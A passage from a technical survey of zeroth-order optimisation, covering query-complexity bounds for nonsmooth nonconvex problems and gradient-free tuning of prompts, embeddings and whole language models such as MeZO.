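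Kornowski and Shamir (2024) found a way round this in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*. The smoothed function's gradient changes at a rate that grows with d, but the function itself is still Lipschitz with the same constant L as f. The guarantee for a method designed for functions with corners depends on L and not on that rate. Such a method finds a Goldstein stationary point of the smoothed function instead of a point where its gradient is short, and this point is also Goldstein stationary for f. If f is smoothed over a radius of δ/2, each gradient of the smoothed function is an average of gradients of f within δ/2. An average of several such gradients, taken at points within δ/2 of x, is therefore an average of gradients of f within δ of x.

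With δ = 0.1, this allows the search to stop at x = 0.05, because smoothing |x| over a radius of 0.05 gives a slope of 0 at x = 0, which is 0.05 away.

Their algorithm keeps a current point x and a move v, which starts at zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Add v to x.
2. Pick a random point z on the line between the old x and the new one.
3. Draw a random sample and a random direction u of length one, measure the sample at z + μu and z − μu with μ = δ/2, and form the two-sided estimate g, including the factor d.
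4. Subtract ηg from v, where η is a step size, and shorten the result to length D if it is longer.

At the end, the algorithm divides the points z into groups of m consecutive points, with mD = δ/2, and returns the average of a randomly chosen group. No move is longer than D, so every point in a group lies within δ/2 of the group's average.

The random point in the second step removes the need for smoothness. The change in a function between two points equals its average slope along the line between them times the distance, so the inner product of g and v equals, on average, the change in the smoothed function. The algorithm has to choose each v before it receives the matching g, as in bandit convex optimisation. The update in the fourth step limits the algorithm's regret over a group, relative to the best fixed move, to order DL√(dm).

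The best fixed move for a group points against the group's average gradient. If that average is longer than ε, repeating the move m times would lower the function by at least mDε, or δε/2. The regret stays below half of this once m is of order dL²/ε². Every such group therefore lowers the function by order δε, and there can be only about Δ/(δε) of them. Multiplying the number of groups by their size gives

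dL²Δ / (δε³)

With L = Δ = 1, the three results compare as follows for the small colour image, ignoring all other constants:

| Method | Order of queries | With d = 3,072 and δ = ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | d^(3/2)/(δε⁴) | 17 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | d^(3/2)/(δε³) | 1.7 billion |
| Kornowski and Shamir | d/(δε³) | 31 million |
| Ghadimi and Lan, smooth functions | d/ε⁴ | 31 million |

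When δ and ε are equal, functions with corners need the same order of queries as smooth ones. On a smooth function the new algorithm also matches the benchmark of Ghadimi and Lan. Averaging k directions in each round cuts the number of rounds by a factor of about k, for k up to d, while the total number of queries stays of the same order. With enough processors, the number of rounds therefore doesn't depend on the dimension.

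The guarantee assumes that the samples' Lipschitz constants have a bounded mean square. Some training data contain rare examples that change the loss enormously, and the mean square may then be infinite. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assumed only that the average of the constants' p-th powers is finite, for some p above 1 and at most 2. They changed the algorithm by shortening any estimate g that exceeds a fixed length, so that one extreme sample can't throw the search off. Their count is of order

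d^(p/(2(p−1))) / (δ ε^((2p−1)/(p−1)))

At p = 2 this is d/(δε³) again. At p = 1.5 it is d^(3/2)/(δε⁴), or 17 billion queries in the example. It grows without limit as p approaches 1. Its dependence on δ and ε matches a known lower bound, and its dependence on d equals the best result for convex functions.

### Whether the costs multiply

An upper bound of d/(δε³) queries doesn't rule out a method that needs fewer. Earlier results had shown that the factors d and 1/(δε³) are each necessary, but on different functions. In the example, these results give lower bounds of 3,072 and 10,000 queries. Together they imply only that 10,000 queries are needed, not 31 million. A method might still learn the useful directions once, using on the order of d queries, and reuse them for the rest of the search.

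*The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski, 2026) proved that order 1/(δε³) gradients are necessary even if every gradient is exact. Its hard function divides the variables into about 1/(δε) blocks of about 1/ε² variables each. Each query can uncover at most one new variable in a block, and the next block stays hidden until the search has uncovered a fixed share of the one before. Until the search reaches the last block, all the nearby gradients lean slightly in a common direction, so no average of them can be shorter than ε. Exact gradients therefore give no advantage over noisy ones on functions with corners, although on smooth functions they cut the count from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε². The proof covers methods that change only variables for which they have already seen a nonzero slope, so it excludes random-direction methods, which change all the variables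 at once.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls*, then proved a lower bound with the full product d/(δε³) for methods that see only function values. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol also did nearly all the work here. Their function is a steady slope with a series of separate bumps. Each bump contains information about the direction to the next, and the last contains the stationary point. The result assumes that the method may query points and return an answer only inside a ball with a radius of order Δ/ε. This assumption matters because the slope goes down forever outside the ball, and the known methods have guarantees only for functions with a lowest value.

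*On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (October 2026) removes the restriction to a ball. It proves that d/ε⁴ noisy queries are necessary for smooth functions and d/(δε³) for Lipschitz ones, wherever the method queries and whatever point it returns. The hard function has about 1/ε² stages, each with its own hidden direction. Reaching a stage moves the centre of a bowl a fixed distance in that direction. Function values give information about the next stage only near the new centre. Each noisy value gives so little information about a direction in d dimensions that finding the centre takes on the order of d/ε² queries. In the example, there are 100 stages of 307,000 queries each.

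One might try to cancel the noise by measuring the same sample at many points. The proof rules this out by building the noise from the same components as the hidden direction's effect, so any combination of measurements that removes the noise also removes the information about that direction.

When L = Δ = 1 and δ = ε, the theorem requires the dimension to be at least of order 1/ε² times a logarithm. At ε = 0.1 that is about 900 times an unspecified constant, so 3,072 variables may not be enough. The bound for Lipschitz functions matches the best method only when Δε/δ is at most L², which means ε ≤ δ if L = Δ = 1. Extensions of the construction cover larger Δ with weaker constants, but for very large Δ the lower bound grows only with the logarithm of Δ, while the number of queries the known methods need grows in proportion to Δ.

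With exact values there is still a gap, as the best orders known at the end of 2026 show:

| Function and measurements | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, random samples | d/ε⁴ | d/ε⁴ |
| Smooth, exact values | d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Lipschitz, random samples | d/(δε³) | d/(δε³) |
| Lipschitz, exact values | d/(δε³) | d/(δε) |
| Lipschitz, exact values, no randomness | exponential in d | exponential in d |

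The example in the fourth row gives two figures, 31 million queries and 307,000. This case includes attacks on a classifier with fixed answers. Kornowski's result suggests that the true number is closer to 31 million, but nobody has proved this for methods that use only function values.

### The price of doing without randomness

Berahas and colleagues found that on smooth functions, random directions offer little that careful one-variable differences don't. Randomness matters much more on functions with corners. Kornowski (2026), in *The Exponential Price of Determinism in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that a deterministic method needs at least about (L/(32ε))^(d/2) queries to guarantee a Goldstein stationary point, even if it sees gradients. Earlier proofs had shown only that the count must grow at least in proportion to d. Jordan and colleagues had asked whether a deterministic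 method could succeed with a number of queries polynomial in d, 1/δ and 1/ε, and this result shows that it can't.

Ding and Yuan (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in *Exponential Deterministic Query Complexity of Goldstein Stationarity*. With L = Δ = 1, δ = 1/2 and ε = 1/8, they showed that any deterministic method needs at least (7/2)^((d−2)/2) queries in the worst case, or about 11 trillion for 50 variables. They also gave a deterministic method that uses only function values and needs at most 1 + 33^(d+1) queries, so the worst-case number of queries does grow exponentially with d. If ε is above about 0.71L, a deterministic method that uses gradients can succeed with a number of queries that doesn't depend on d. The range between L/3 and 0.71L is still open.

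The proofs work because a deterministic method is predictable. Suppose the answer to every query is that the function slopes in the same direction e near the queried point. The method's whole list of queries is then fixed in advance, so one can build a function that slopes in direction e on a tiny patch around each listed point and in other directions elsewhere. All these slopes point partly along a second direction w, so no average of them comes close to zero, and none of the listed points is stationary. In high dimensions such a w exists until the list becomes exponentially long. A method that queries at a random position near each point almost always misses the patches and gets the slopes outside them.

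The bound applies to a search that measures every variable in a fixed order with a fixed perturbation size, because such a search is deterministic. ZOO chooses its variables at random but always measures at the current point, whereas the methods with guarantees also choose their measurement points at random from a ball.

### Stationary points and successful attacks

The theorems guarantee only a stationary point, but an attacker wants a wrong label. With a loss like ZOO's, a search may end at a stationary point where the loss is 5 and the classifier still gives the right answer. The theorems don't limit how far the final value may lie above the lowest one, and they apply to a classifier's scores but not its labels. However, an attacker has little use for a guarantee of reaching a stationary point, because a single query shows whether the image fools the classifier. Someone tuning a model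 can likewise measure its error on held-out examples.

Most attacks also limit how much each pixel value can change, but most of the theorems don't include such limits. Suppose the loss falls steadily as one pixel value rises, and the attack may raise that value by at most 0.05. Raising it by 0.05 is the best allowed choice, but the loss is still falling just as steeply there, so the point isn't stationary in Goldstein's ordinary sense. A suitable definition has to let the limit cancel the part of the slope that pushes against it. *Deterministic Oracle Complexity for Goldstein Stationarity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Constraints* (2026) notes that the lower bound for the ball doesn't cover constraints. It proves bounds for constrained problems, but only for deterministic methods. Some zeroth-order algorithms have guarantees for constrained problems, but their definition of a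 stationary point depends on the step size.

The algorithm's settings in these theorems also depend on L and Δ, which a black-box user rarely knows. Even when both equal 1, the settings are impractical. In the example, a group has about 307,000 rounds and a total length of 0.05, so each move is at most about 0.00000016 long. Ten thousand queries would move the image less than a thousandth of the distance that ZOO's attack on the bagel needed.

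In practice, people choose the settings by trial. Chen and colleagues used their method and that of Lin and colleagues to attack all 10,000 test images in each of two collections, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They set δ to 0.01, tried several batch sizes and step sizes, and halved the step size whenever ten iterations brought no improvement. To keep each pixel value within 0.2 of the original, they added a projection that their proof doesn't cover. Their method fooled the networks more often than Lin and colleagues' method for the same number of queries. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, since they chose from 27 combinations of settings for their own method and nine for the other.

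Successful attacks have needed far fewer queries than the worst case. For an Inception-v3 image, d/(δε³) is about 2.7 billion at δ = ε = 0.1, while the Gaussian attack took a median of 11,550 queries, fewer than one per variable. The hard functions in the lower bounds have a new hidden direction at every stage, unrelated to the earlier ones, so information from one stage doesn't help with the next. The gradients of image classifiers are more regular, and the bandit attack uses this regularity.

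## Tuning learned embeddings from scores alone, 2022 to 2026

Large language models, like image classifiers, have a regularity that reduces the number of queries needed. A few hundred well-chosen numbers can adapt a language model to a new task. Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022) used this in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service* to adapt a model with 355 million weights by searching over 500 numbers and reading only the model's outputs.

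### Why embeddings suit the method

An embedding is continuous, unlike a word, and it is also small. RoBERTa-large, the model Sun and colleagues used, represents each word with 1,024 numbers. A soft prompt of 50 vectors therefore has 51,200 numbers, about one for every 7,000 weights in the model.

A language model may turn the embedding into sampled text, or a generator may turn it into a picture, and a person or a separate program may then judge the result. No gradient passes through a choice between words or through a person's opinion, but the final score is still a function of the embedding.

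In most of the experiments below, a gradient existed, but the researchers did not use it because the weights were private or memory was limited. Memory matters even for a soft prompt, because backpropagation has to go through the whole model although only one vector changes.

### One update, and the noise in it

Suppose a user wants an image generator to draw a particular toy and tunes the embedding e of an invented word to stand for it. A judge gives each picture a penalty, which is lower for a better likeness. For each update, the user picks a random direction u, generates one picture with e + μu in the prompt and another with e − μu, and moves e according to the two-sided estimate from their penalties. With μ = 0.01 and penalties of 0.412 and 0.404, the estimated slope along u is (0.412 − 0.404) / 0.02 = 0.4.

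Generators start from random numbers, so the same embedding gives a different picture, and a different penalty, on every run. If the penalty typically varies by 0.1 between runs, the difference between two separate runs varies by about 0.14. Dividing by 2μ = 0.02 turns this into an error of about 7 in a slope of 0.4. Giving both probes the same seed, the number that determines the computer's random numbers, starts both pictures from the same noise. Most of the error then cancels, as it does when two measurements use the same training image.

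Using the same random seed for both runs helps less with text than with pictures, because a language model picks whole words. Suppose the model chooses between two words with penalties 1 and 0, and the probe raises the probability of the first from 0.50 to 0.51. The model draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the first word if the number is below that probability. With a shared seed, the two runs pick different words only when the number falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which happens 1% of the time. With separate seeds, they differ half the time. The difference in penalty averages 0.01 either way, but its variance is about 0.01 with a shared seed and 0.5 with separate ones, so using separate seeds takes about 50 times as many repeats.

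Even with a shared seed, a smaller μ makes the slope noisier. Halving μ halves the chance that the two runs pick different words but quadruples the factor 1/(2μ)² in the variance, so the variance doubles. With separate seeds it quadruples. The seed should change between updates, since otherwise the search tunes the embedding to a single random outcome.

### Searching in a subspace

Even with noiseless scores, the estimate's spread grows with d, and the soft prompt above has 51,200 variables. A subspace estimator probes fewer directions. Let P be a matrix with d rows and r columns, where the columns have length one and are at right angles to each other, and let u be a Gaussian vector of only r numbers. The search probes x + μPu instead of x + μu. For small μ, the slope along Pu is gᵀPu, where g is the gradient, and multiplying the slope by the direction gives the estimate

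P u uᵀ Pᵀ g

The average of uuᵀ is the r × r identity matrix, so the estimate averages to PPᵀg. This is the projection of g onto the subspace, the part of g that a combination of P's columns can express. Liu and colleagues use this calculation in their 2026 position paper to argue for working in subspaces. When μ is not small, the same result holds for the gradient of a smoothed function, which *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) defines by averaging only over perturbations within the subspace.

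The columns of P are orthonormal, so Pu has the same length as u. The earlier calculation of the spread therefore holds with r in place of d, and the mean squared length of the estimate is (r + 2)‖Pᵀg‖². For a soft prompt of 51,200 numbers and a subspace of 500 dimensions, the multiplier falls from 51,202 to 502.

A search restricted to a subspace misses any part of the gradient outside it. The function x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃² has the gradient (2, 4, 6) at (1, 1, 1). If P has the single column (0, 0.6, 0.8), the estimate averages (0, 4.32, 5.76), which keeps 93% of the gradient's squared length, and its variance is 104, compared with 224 when searching all three coordinates. If the column is instead (3, 0, −1)/√10, at right angles to the gradient, the slope is zero and the search stays at a value of 6, although the function's minimum is 0.

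A random subspace keeps on average only r/d of the gradient's squared length, or about 1% in the soft-prompt example. The smaller spread allows longer steps, which offset this loss. With the best step size, the guaranteed progress per step is ‖Pᵀg‖²/(2(r + 2)L), where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. For a random subspace this averages about ‖g‖²/(2dL), the same as for a search over all the variables. Choosing a new random subspace at every step therefore doesn't improve worst-case progress.

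Any saving has to come from the function itself. Its gradients may lie mostly in a few directions, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that this often happens in training deep networks. Or good solutions may be plentiful. In three dimensions, a random line almost never meets a given line, but a random plane almost always does. In the same way, if the good settings of a model fill all but k of its dimensions, a random subspace with k or more dimensions is likely to contain one. Sun and colleagues point to earlier work in which tuning a few hundred numbers, spread over all of RoBERTa's weights by a random matrix, gave 90% of the performance of tuning every weight. The smallest number of tuned values that gives satisfactory results is called the intrinsic dimension.

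A search can also reduce the risk of a bad subspace by changing it periodically. *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (2026) uses random orthogonal columns and draws new ones at fixed intervals, so a direction that one subspace misses may appear in the next.

### Soft prompts for language models

RoBERTa predicts missing words, so Sun and colleagues classified film reviews by adding "It was ___" to the text and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "bad" in the blank. They placed 50 tunable vectors before the text and wrote them as p₀ + Az, where p₀ holds the embeddings of random words, A is a fixed random matrix and z contains the 500 numbers they searched over.

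They used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, with 20 candidates per round, instead of estimating a gradient. CMA-ES draws the candidates from a Gaussian distribution and reshapes it as the search proceeds, so that later candidates favour directions that have worked. A budget of 8,000 queries allows 400 rounds.

Each query scored all the training examples, 16 for each class. A two-class task therefore used 32 texts per query and 256,000 text evaluations in total. Because every query used the same examples, the same prompt always gave the same loss, with no sampling noise. The search worked much better on a loss computed from the model's scores than on the number of correct answers, which changes only in jumps.

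*BBTv2* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022) extended the method by placing tunable vectors at each of the model's 24 layers. These vectors contain 1.2 million numbers in total, reduced to 12,000 by giving each layer its own 500-dimensional subspace. The search improves one layer at a time, so the 8,000 queries allow only about 333 per layer. The argument for tuning the layers separately is that each adds its output to what came before, so their contributions sum. But the layers are not truly independent, because each also takes the earlier layers' outputs as its input.

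The average scores over seven language tasks were as follows:

| Method | Gradients | Numbers tuned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | no | 0 | 62.6 |
| Prompt tuning | yes | 50,000 | 63.5 |
| P-Tuning v2, prompts at every layer | yes | 1.2 million | 70.5 |
| Black-Box Tuning | no | 500 | 73.0 |
| Tuning the whole model | yes | 355 million | 78.9 |
| BBTv2 | no | 12,000 | 79.0 |

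The average for Black-Box Tuning includes a run of 20,000 queries on one task with 14 classes. With 8,000 queries on every task, its average was 71.9. Its average rose to 83.9 when the search on the three sentence-pair tasks started from a prompt trained on public data, but that training used gradients. Gradient-based prompt tuning from the same start averaged 74.4.

The evolution strategy did better than gradient descent on new texts with the same kind of prompt, which is surprising because it had less information. Gradient descent reduced the training loss faster, but Sun and colleagues suspected that it had overfitted the few training examples. The comparison changed both the search method and the number of values tuned, which was about 50,000 for gradient descent and 500 for the evolution strategy. The gradient baseline was also weak, scoring 68.2% on film reviews, while the hand-written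 prompt scored 79.8% with no tuning. The result shows that a small search space helps when examples are scarce, but not that a search without gradients finds lower losses.

Black-box tuning compared better with gradient-based tuning on larger models. On a news classification task with the T5 family of models, gradient-based tuning of prompts at every layer did better on the two smaller models (60 and 220 million weights), and black-box tuning did better on the two larger ones (740 million and 3 billion). On a Chinese model with 11 billion weights, BBTv2 scored 86.4 and 59.1 on two tasks, about the same as tuning the whole model (86.1 and 58.8).

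The scale of the random matrix A also matters. Each number in the prompt is a sum of 500 products, so its typical size is √500 times the product of the typical sizes of the entries of A and z. If A's entries are too small, the prompt vectors stay much closer to zero than real word embeddings, and the search is slow. BBTv2 sets the scale of A so that the prompt vectors match word embeddings in size. With the original matrix, black-box tuning on two other models reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but hardly improved on new ones.

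All these tests used few examples. With more data, each query would have to use a random batch, and Sun and colleagues expected to need a different optimiser to cope with the noise. *CBP-Tuning* (2025) notes that black-box optimisation applied directly to large language models often performs poorly on some tasks. In *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025), Fu, Zhang and colleagues combined zeroth-order prompt tuning with a search for flat minima, where small changes to the prompt barely raise the loss. They report better results than earlier methods on text classification and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

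### Prompts for image classifiers

The model CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so it can classify images by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". People can adapt it by tuning vectors in the text or by adding a pattern, called a visual prompt, to the image.

Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *BlackVIP*, tuned visual prompts with Spall's simultaneous perturbation. A single pattern has 69,000 values, too many for an accurate gradient estimate, so they built a small network that produces a different pattern for each image. Most of the network is a fixed, pretrained encoder, and only about 9,000 numbers need tuning. ZOO's low-resolution noise grid reduces the number of variables in a similar way. They also added momentum to the updates and estimated the gradient at the point where the momentum would carry the search next. On a satellite-image task this raised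 accuracy from 69.4% to 73.1%. Pretraining the encoder mattered more, since an untrained one gave only 49.5%.

The method needs much less memory than backpropagation. With the larger of two CLIP models, it used 3.3 gigabytes, while gradient-based visual prompting used 44.6.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *ZIP*, first tested how the length of the text prompt affects zeroth-order tuning. Going from one vector to eight improved the result when they tuned with gradients, but without gradients every increase made training slower and the result worse. They therefore compressed an eight-vector prompt to 417 numbers. Each vector is represented by 62 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands to full size. The 62 × 8 table of these numbers is the product of smaller tables, plus one column of 62 numbers that all eight vectors share. Sharing this column raised average accuracy from 60.2% to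 62.4%.

They also capped the length of each gradient estimate at √417, about 20.4, because the typical spread of an estimate grows with the square root of the number of variables. This limit needs no tuning, and on two tasks it did about as well as the best of a range of other limits.

Both groups used 16 training images per class and had 13 tasks in common. Oh and colleagues had one more task and allowed many more queries than Park and colleagues, who limited every method to 5,000. BAR, an earlier black-box method, adds one fixed pattern around every image.

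| Method | Average accuracy, Oh and colleagues | Average accuracy, Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| BAR | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| BlackVIP | 64.0% | 56.6% |
| ZIP | – | 63.4% |
| Visual prompt tuned with gradients | 71.1% | – |

BlackVIP improved on the untuned model on 13 of the 14 tasks in its own tests, but with 5,000 queries it scored slightly below the untuned model on average, so the benefit of tuning without gradients depends heavily on the query budget. Even with the larger budget, tuning with gradients scored about seven points higher than BlackVIP. BlackVIP did better than the gradient method on a test with coloured digits, where the link between colour and digit reversed between training and testing, probably because BlackVIP adapts its pattern to each image.

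ZIP uses about 12 queries per tuned number, and on one task, recognising pet breeds, it trained about as fast as gradient descent. On recognising flowers and on ImageNet, however, the hand-written prompt scored slightly higher than ZIP.

*SharpZO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses its early queries to find a good starting point. It first runs CMA-ES, shifted towards the worst nearby point so that the search prefers flat regions, usually for fewer than 100 steps. It then switches to the two-point estimator, perturbing only the variables that seem to matter most. This is also a subspace estimator, with single coordinates as the columns of P. To choose the coordinates, SharpZO measures the slope in each variable separately, which is practical only because the prompt is so small. Yang and colleagues report average gains of up to 7% over other methods that only run the model forwards. They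 also write that earlier zeroth-order tuning of such models remains substantially worse than tuning with backpropagation.

### A new word for an image generator

Textual inversion teaches an image generator a new concept, such as a particular toy, from a few photographs. It adds an invented word to the vocabulary and tunes that word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. The loss measures the model's error in predicting the noise added to the photographs when the prompt contains the new word.

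Textual inversion normally uses gradients, but *Gradient-Free Textual Inversion* (Fei, Fan and Huang, 2023) replaced them with CMA-ES, using 30 candidates per round in a 256-dimensional subspace and 8,000 to 13,000 steps. The loss depends on how much noise the photographs contain, so all candidates in a round must be scored at the same noise level. Otherwise, one might score best because it was tested on an easier picture.

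The search started from a weighted average of existing word embeddings, with more weight on words that CLIP matched to the photographs. After 5,000 steps, this gave results comparable to 10,000 steps from a random start. The search was limited to a subspace built from either the directions in which real word embeddings vary most or random directions scaled to match real embeddings. Eight people judged whether pictures for 50 concepts matched the original photographs. They accepted 88.2% of the pictures from the subspace search, 81.3% from standard textual inversion and 57.6% from a gradient-free search over the full embedding. The gap between the two gradient-free searches is the clearest evidence for the subspace, since both used the same information. The lead over standard textual inversion, which uses gradients, is less certain with only eight judges.

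Later work makes the savings look smaller. *Mix-Opt* (2025) reports that ZOODiP, a zeroth-order method for the same kind of task, needed over 30,000 iterations. Mix-Opt instead uses backpropagation on low-resolution images, which takes little memory, and zeroth-order steps on high-resolution ones. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) trains a small network to predict the embedding instead of searching for it. Prediction takes 2 seconds per concept, compared with 2,400 for standard textual inversion.

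### Rankings instead of scores

People find it hard to give a picture an exact score but easy to say which of two pictures is better. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) builds a gradient estimate from such comparisons. The method draws two Gaussian directions, u₁ and u₂, and a person picks the better of x + μu₁ and x + μu₂. The estimate is the worse direction minus the better one, so a step against it moves towards the better point.

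For small μ, the result of the comparison depends only on the sign of gᵀ(u₁ − u₂). The components of u₁ − u₂ perpendicular to the gradient average to zero, and the component along the gradient always has the right sign, so the average estimate points exactly along the gradient. Its length is always 2/√π, or about 1.13, however steep the function is, so the step size has to shrink as the search approaches a minimum.

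With more than two points, Tang and colleagues average the estimate over all pairs whose order is known. A person who ranks five pictures provides ten such pairs. The resulting update moves towards the best picture with weight 0.4 and the second best with weight 0.2, and away from the fourth with weight 0.2 and the worst with weight 0.4. The third has weight zero.

Fully ranking a few pictures gives a better gradient estimate than picking only the best from a long list. If the person picks one picture out of a hundred, every known pair contains that picture, so the random direction that produced it never averages out. For a nearly linear function of d variables, the squared cosine between the estimate and the gradient is then about 6.3/d. Ranking ten pictures completely gives about 7.8/d, and knowing ten exact values gives about 10/d. Tang and colleagues also found, in tests on two functions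 of 100 variables, that ten fully ranked points did better than the best of a hundred. In three simulated robot-control tasks, a method given only the ranking of five attempts performed about as well as one given their exact scores.

They proved that for smooth functions, the smallest gradient found in T rounds has a length of order √(d/T). Reaching length ε therefore takes on the order of d/ε² rounds, the same order as with exact values. The proof assumes error-free rankings. The method was also robust to ranking errors in their tests, but they had no theory for that case.

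CMA-ES also uses only the order of its candidates, so the prompt searches of Sun and colleagues could in principle run on rankings alone. Tang and colleagues argue that such heuristics often lack guarantees, and their method learned faster than CMA-ES on all three robot tasks.

For their main demonstration, they tuned the random starting noise from which Stable Diffusion generates a picture. They used a sampler that adds no further randomness, so small changes to the noise usually gave similar pictures. In each round a person ranked several pictures, then picked the best from the current picture and new ones the algorithm had made with several step sizes. The perturbation has to be large enough for the person to see a difference, although a small one is better in theory.

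After a few rounds, the pictures had more accurate fingers and eyes, and one showed the orange juice specified in the prompt. When CLIP's score for how well the picture matched the text replaced the person's ranking, some results were worse than the starting pictures. The evidence is only a handful of examples, and the researchers did the ranking themselves. The starting noise has 16,384 numbers for a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, so a ranking of ten pictures gives a direction whose cosine with the gradient is only about 0.02. Some of the improvement probably comes from a person choosing the best of many pictures.

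### Interfaces that accept only text

Most commercial language models accept text, not embeddings. Sun and colleagues assumed a service that takes the 50 prompt vectors and returns the scores of chosen words. BBTv2 needs a service that accepts vectors at every layer. The setting is only partly black-box, because such services would keep their weights private but give more access than customers usually get. *CBP-Tuning* needs access at only one point, just after the embedding layer, but ordinary text interfaces don't offer that either. Visual prompts avoid the problem because an image is already a list of numbers. Anyone who can send pictures to a classifier and read its scores can run BlackVIP, and Oh and colleagues estimated that 10,000 queries to a commercial service would cost $12.

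Turning a tuned vector into text by replacing it with the nearest word may lose whatever the tuning gained, because the vector may lie far from every word. InstructZero, a 2023 method described in *CBP-Tuning*, avoids this by tuning vectors placed before the input of an open model, which then writes an instruction in ordinary words. The closed model receives the instruction, and its performance becomes the score. The search, here Bayesian optimisation, stays continuous even though the closed model receives only text. The search can reach only the instructions that the open model can write.

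According to *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), gradient-free methods that describe a target picture in ordinary words produce readable prompts, but the pictures made from them often differ substantially from the target. Textual inversion uses an invented word because it can capture details that no existing word describes. However, the word's embedding works only with the model it was tuned for, or with models that share the same text encoder.

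When each query costs money, a user may do better to build a local model that imitates the original. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) fits a statistical model to a language model's answers on a small set of examples, then trains a small proxy model against it. This raised average accuracy from 55.92% to 86.85% with 1.38% of the queries needed by a method that queries the service throughout training. Substitute models save queries in the same way in attacks on image classifiers.

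## From embeddings to whole models, 2023 to 2026

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) tuned a language model with 13 billion weights using 40,000 queries. If the number of queries grew in proportion to the dimension d, a search as easy as the Gaussian attack on Inception-v3 would take about 560 million queries on a model of that size. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries on photographs with 268,203 values each, and the language model has about 48,000 times as many weights.

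### Two forward passes and a seed

Their method, MeZO, uses the two-sided estimator with a single Gaussian direction per step. The estimator itself was old, and the new part was the small amount of memory it took. A direction u contains one number for every weight, so storing it would double the memory needed to run the model. MeZO stores only the seed of the random number generator and regenerates u whenever it needs it. Each step goes as follows:

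1. Draw a batch of training examples and a seed.
2. Add μu to the weights and measure the loss on the batch.
3. Subtract 2μu and measure the loss on the same batch.
4. Add μu to restore the weights, and compute the slope from the two losses.
5. Subtract the step size times the slope times u.

If μ = 0.001 and the two losses are 2.310 and 2.306, the estimated slope is 2. With a step size of 0.000001, a weight whose entry in u is 0.5 then falls by 0.000001.

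Backpropagation with Adam has to hold the intermediate results, the gradient and the running averages in memory as well as the weights. On one graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, Malladi and colleagues could tune a model with 30 billion weights using MeZO, but only one with 2.7 billion using Adam.

A random seed and the 20,000 slopes are enough to rebuild the tuned model from the original. At two bytes per slope, they take up less than 0.1 megabytes. The total change to the weights is therefore a combination of 20,000 random directions. As in the search for soft prompts, this can only work if good settings are so common that a tiny random part of the space contains some. Malladi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning can succeed within fewer than 200 dimensions.

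### Results on 11 tasks

They tuned OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of each task. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps and Adam for 625. The MeZO scores below are the best of three versions. One tuned all the weights, one tuned a soft prompt at every layer, and one used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model.

| Task | Untuned | MeZO | Adam, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
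| Film reviews (SST-2) | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 59.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Whether a word has the same sense twice (WiC) | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Whether a writer is committed to a claim (CB) | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| Filling a gap in a news story (ReCoRD) | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |

MeZO beat Adam or came within one point of it on 7 of the 11 tasks. On two of those seven, ReCoRD and a cause-and-effect task, tuning with Adam made the model worse, so Adam was a poor baseline there.

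MeZO can also optimise accuracy directly, even though accuracy changes only in jumps. A smaller model tuned this way reached 92.7% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 93.3% using the usual smooth loss. It reached only 68.6% when sorting questions by type, compared with 94.3% using the smooth loss.

### Curvature in a few directions

For smooth functions measured on random samples, the worst-case number of queries is d/ε⁴, where d is the number of weights. With 13 billion weights and ε = 0.1, that is 130 trillion. Malladi and colleagues attributed the difference between this count and the number needed in practice to the shape of the loss.

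The factor of d comes from the bound on overshooting, ½Lh²(d + 2)‖g‖² for a step of size h, where g is the gradient and L the largest curvature. That bound allows for curvature L in every direction. If most directions are nearly flat, the random part of the step adds little overshoot. On average, the curvature along a Gaussian direction equals the sum of the curvatures along d perpendicular axes. Dividing this sum by L gives the effective rank r, which can replace d in the bound.

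The function x₁² + 2x₂² + 3x₃² has curvatures 2, 4 and 6. Their sum, 12, is twice the largest, so r is 2. Adding 997 variables that don't affect the value raises d to 1,000 but leaves r at 2. The best guaranteed step size is 1/24 using r, instead of 1/6,012 using d, and the search runs about 250 times faster than the bound with d implies.

For OPT-13B, the typical cosine between a single gradient estimate and the true gradient is about 0.000009. Nearly all of each step is therefore noise, but according to this explanation, most of that noise moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss.

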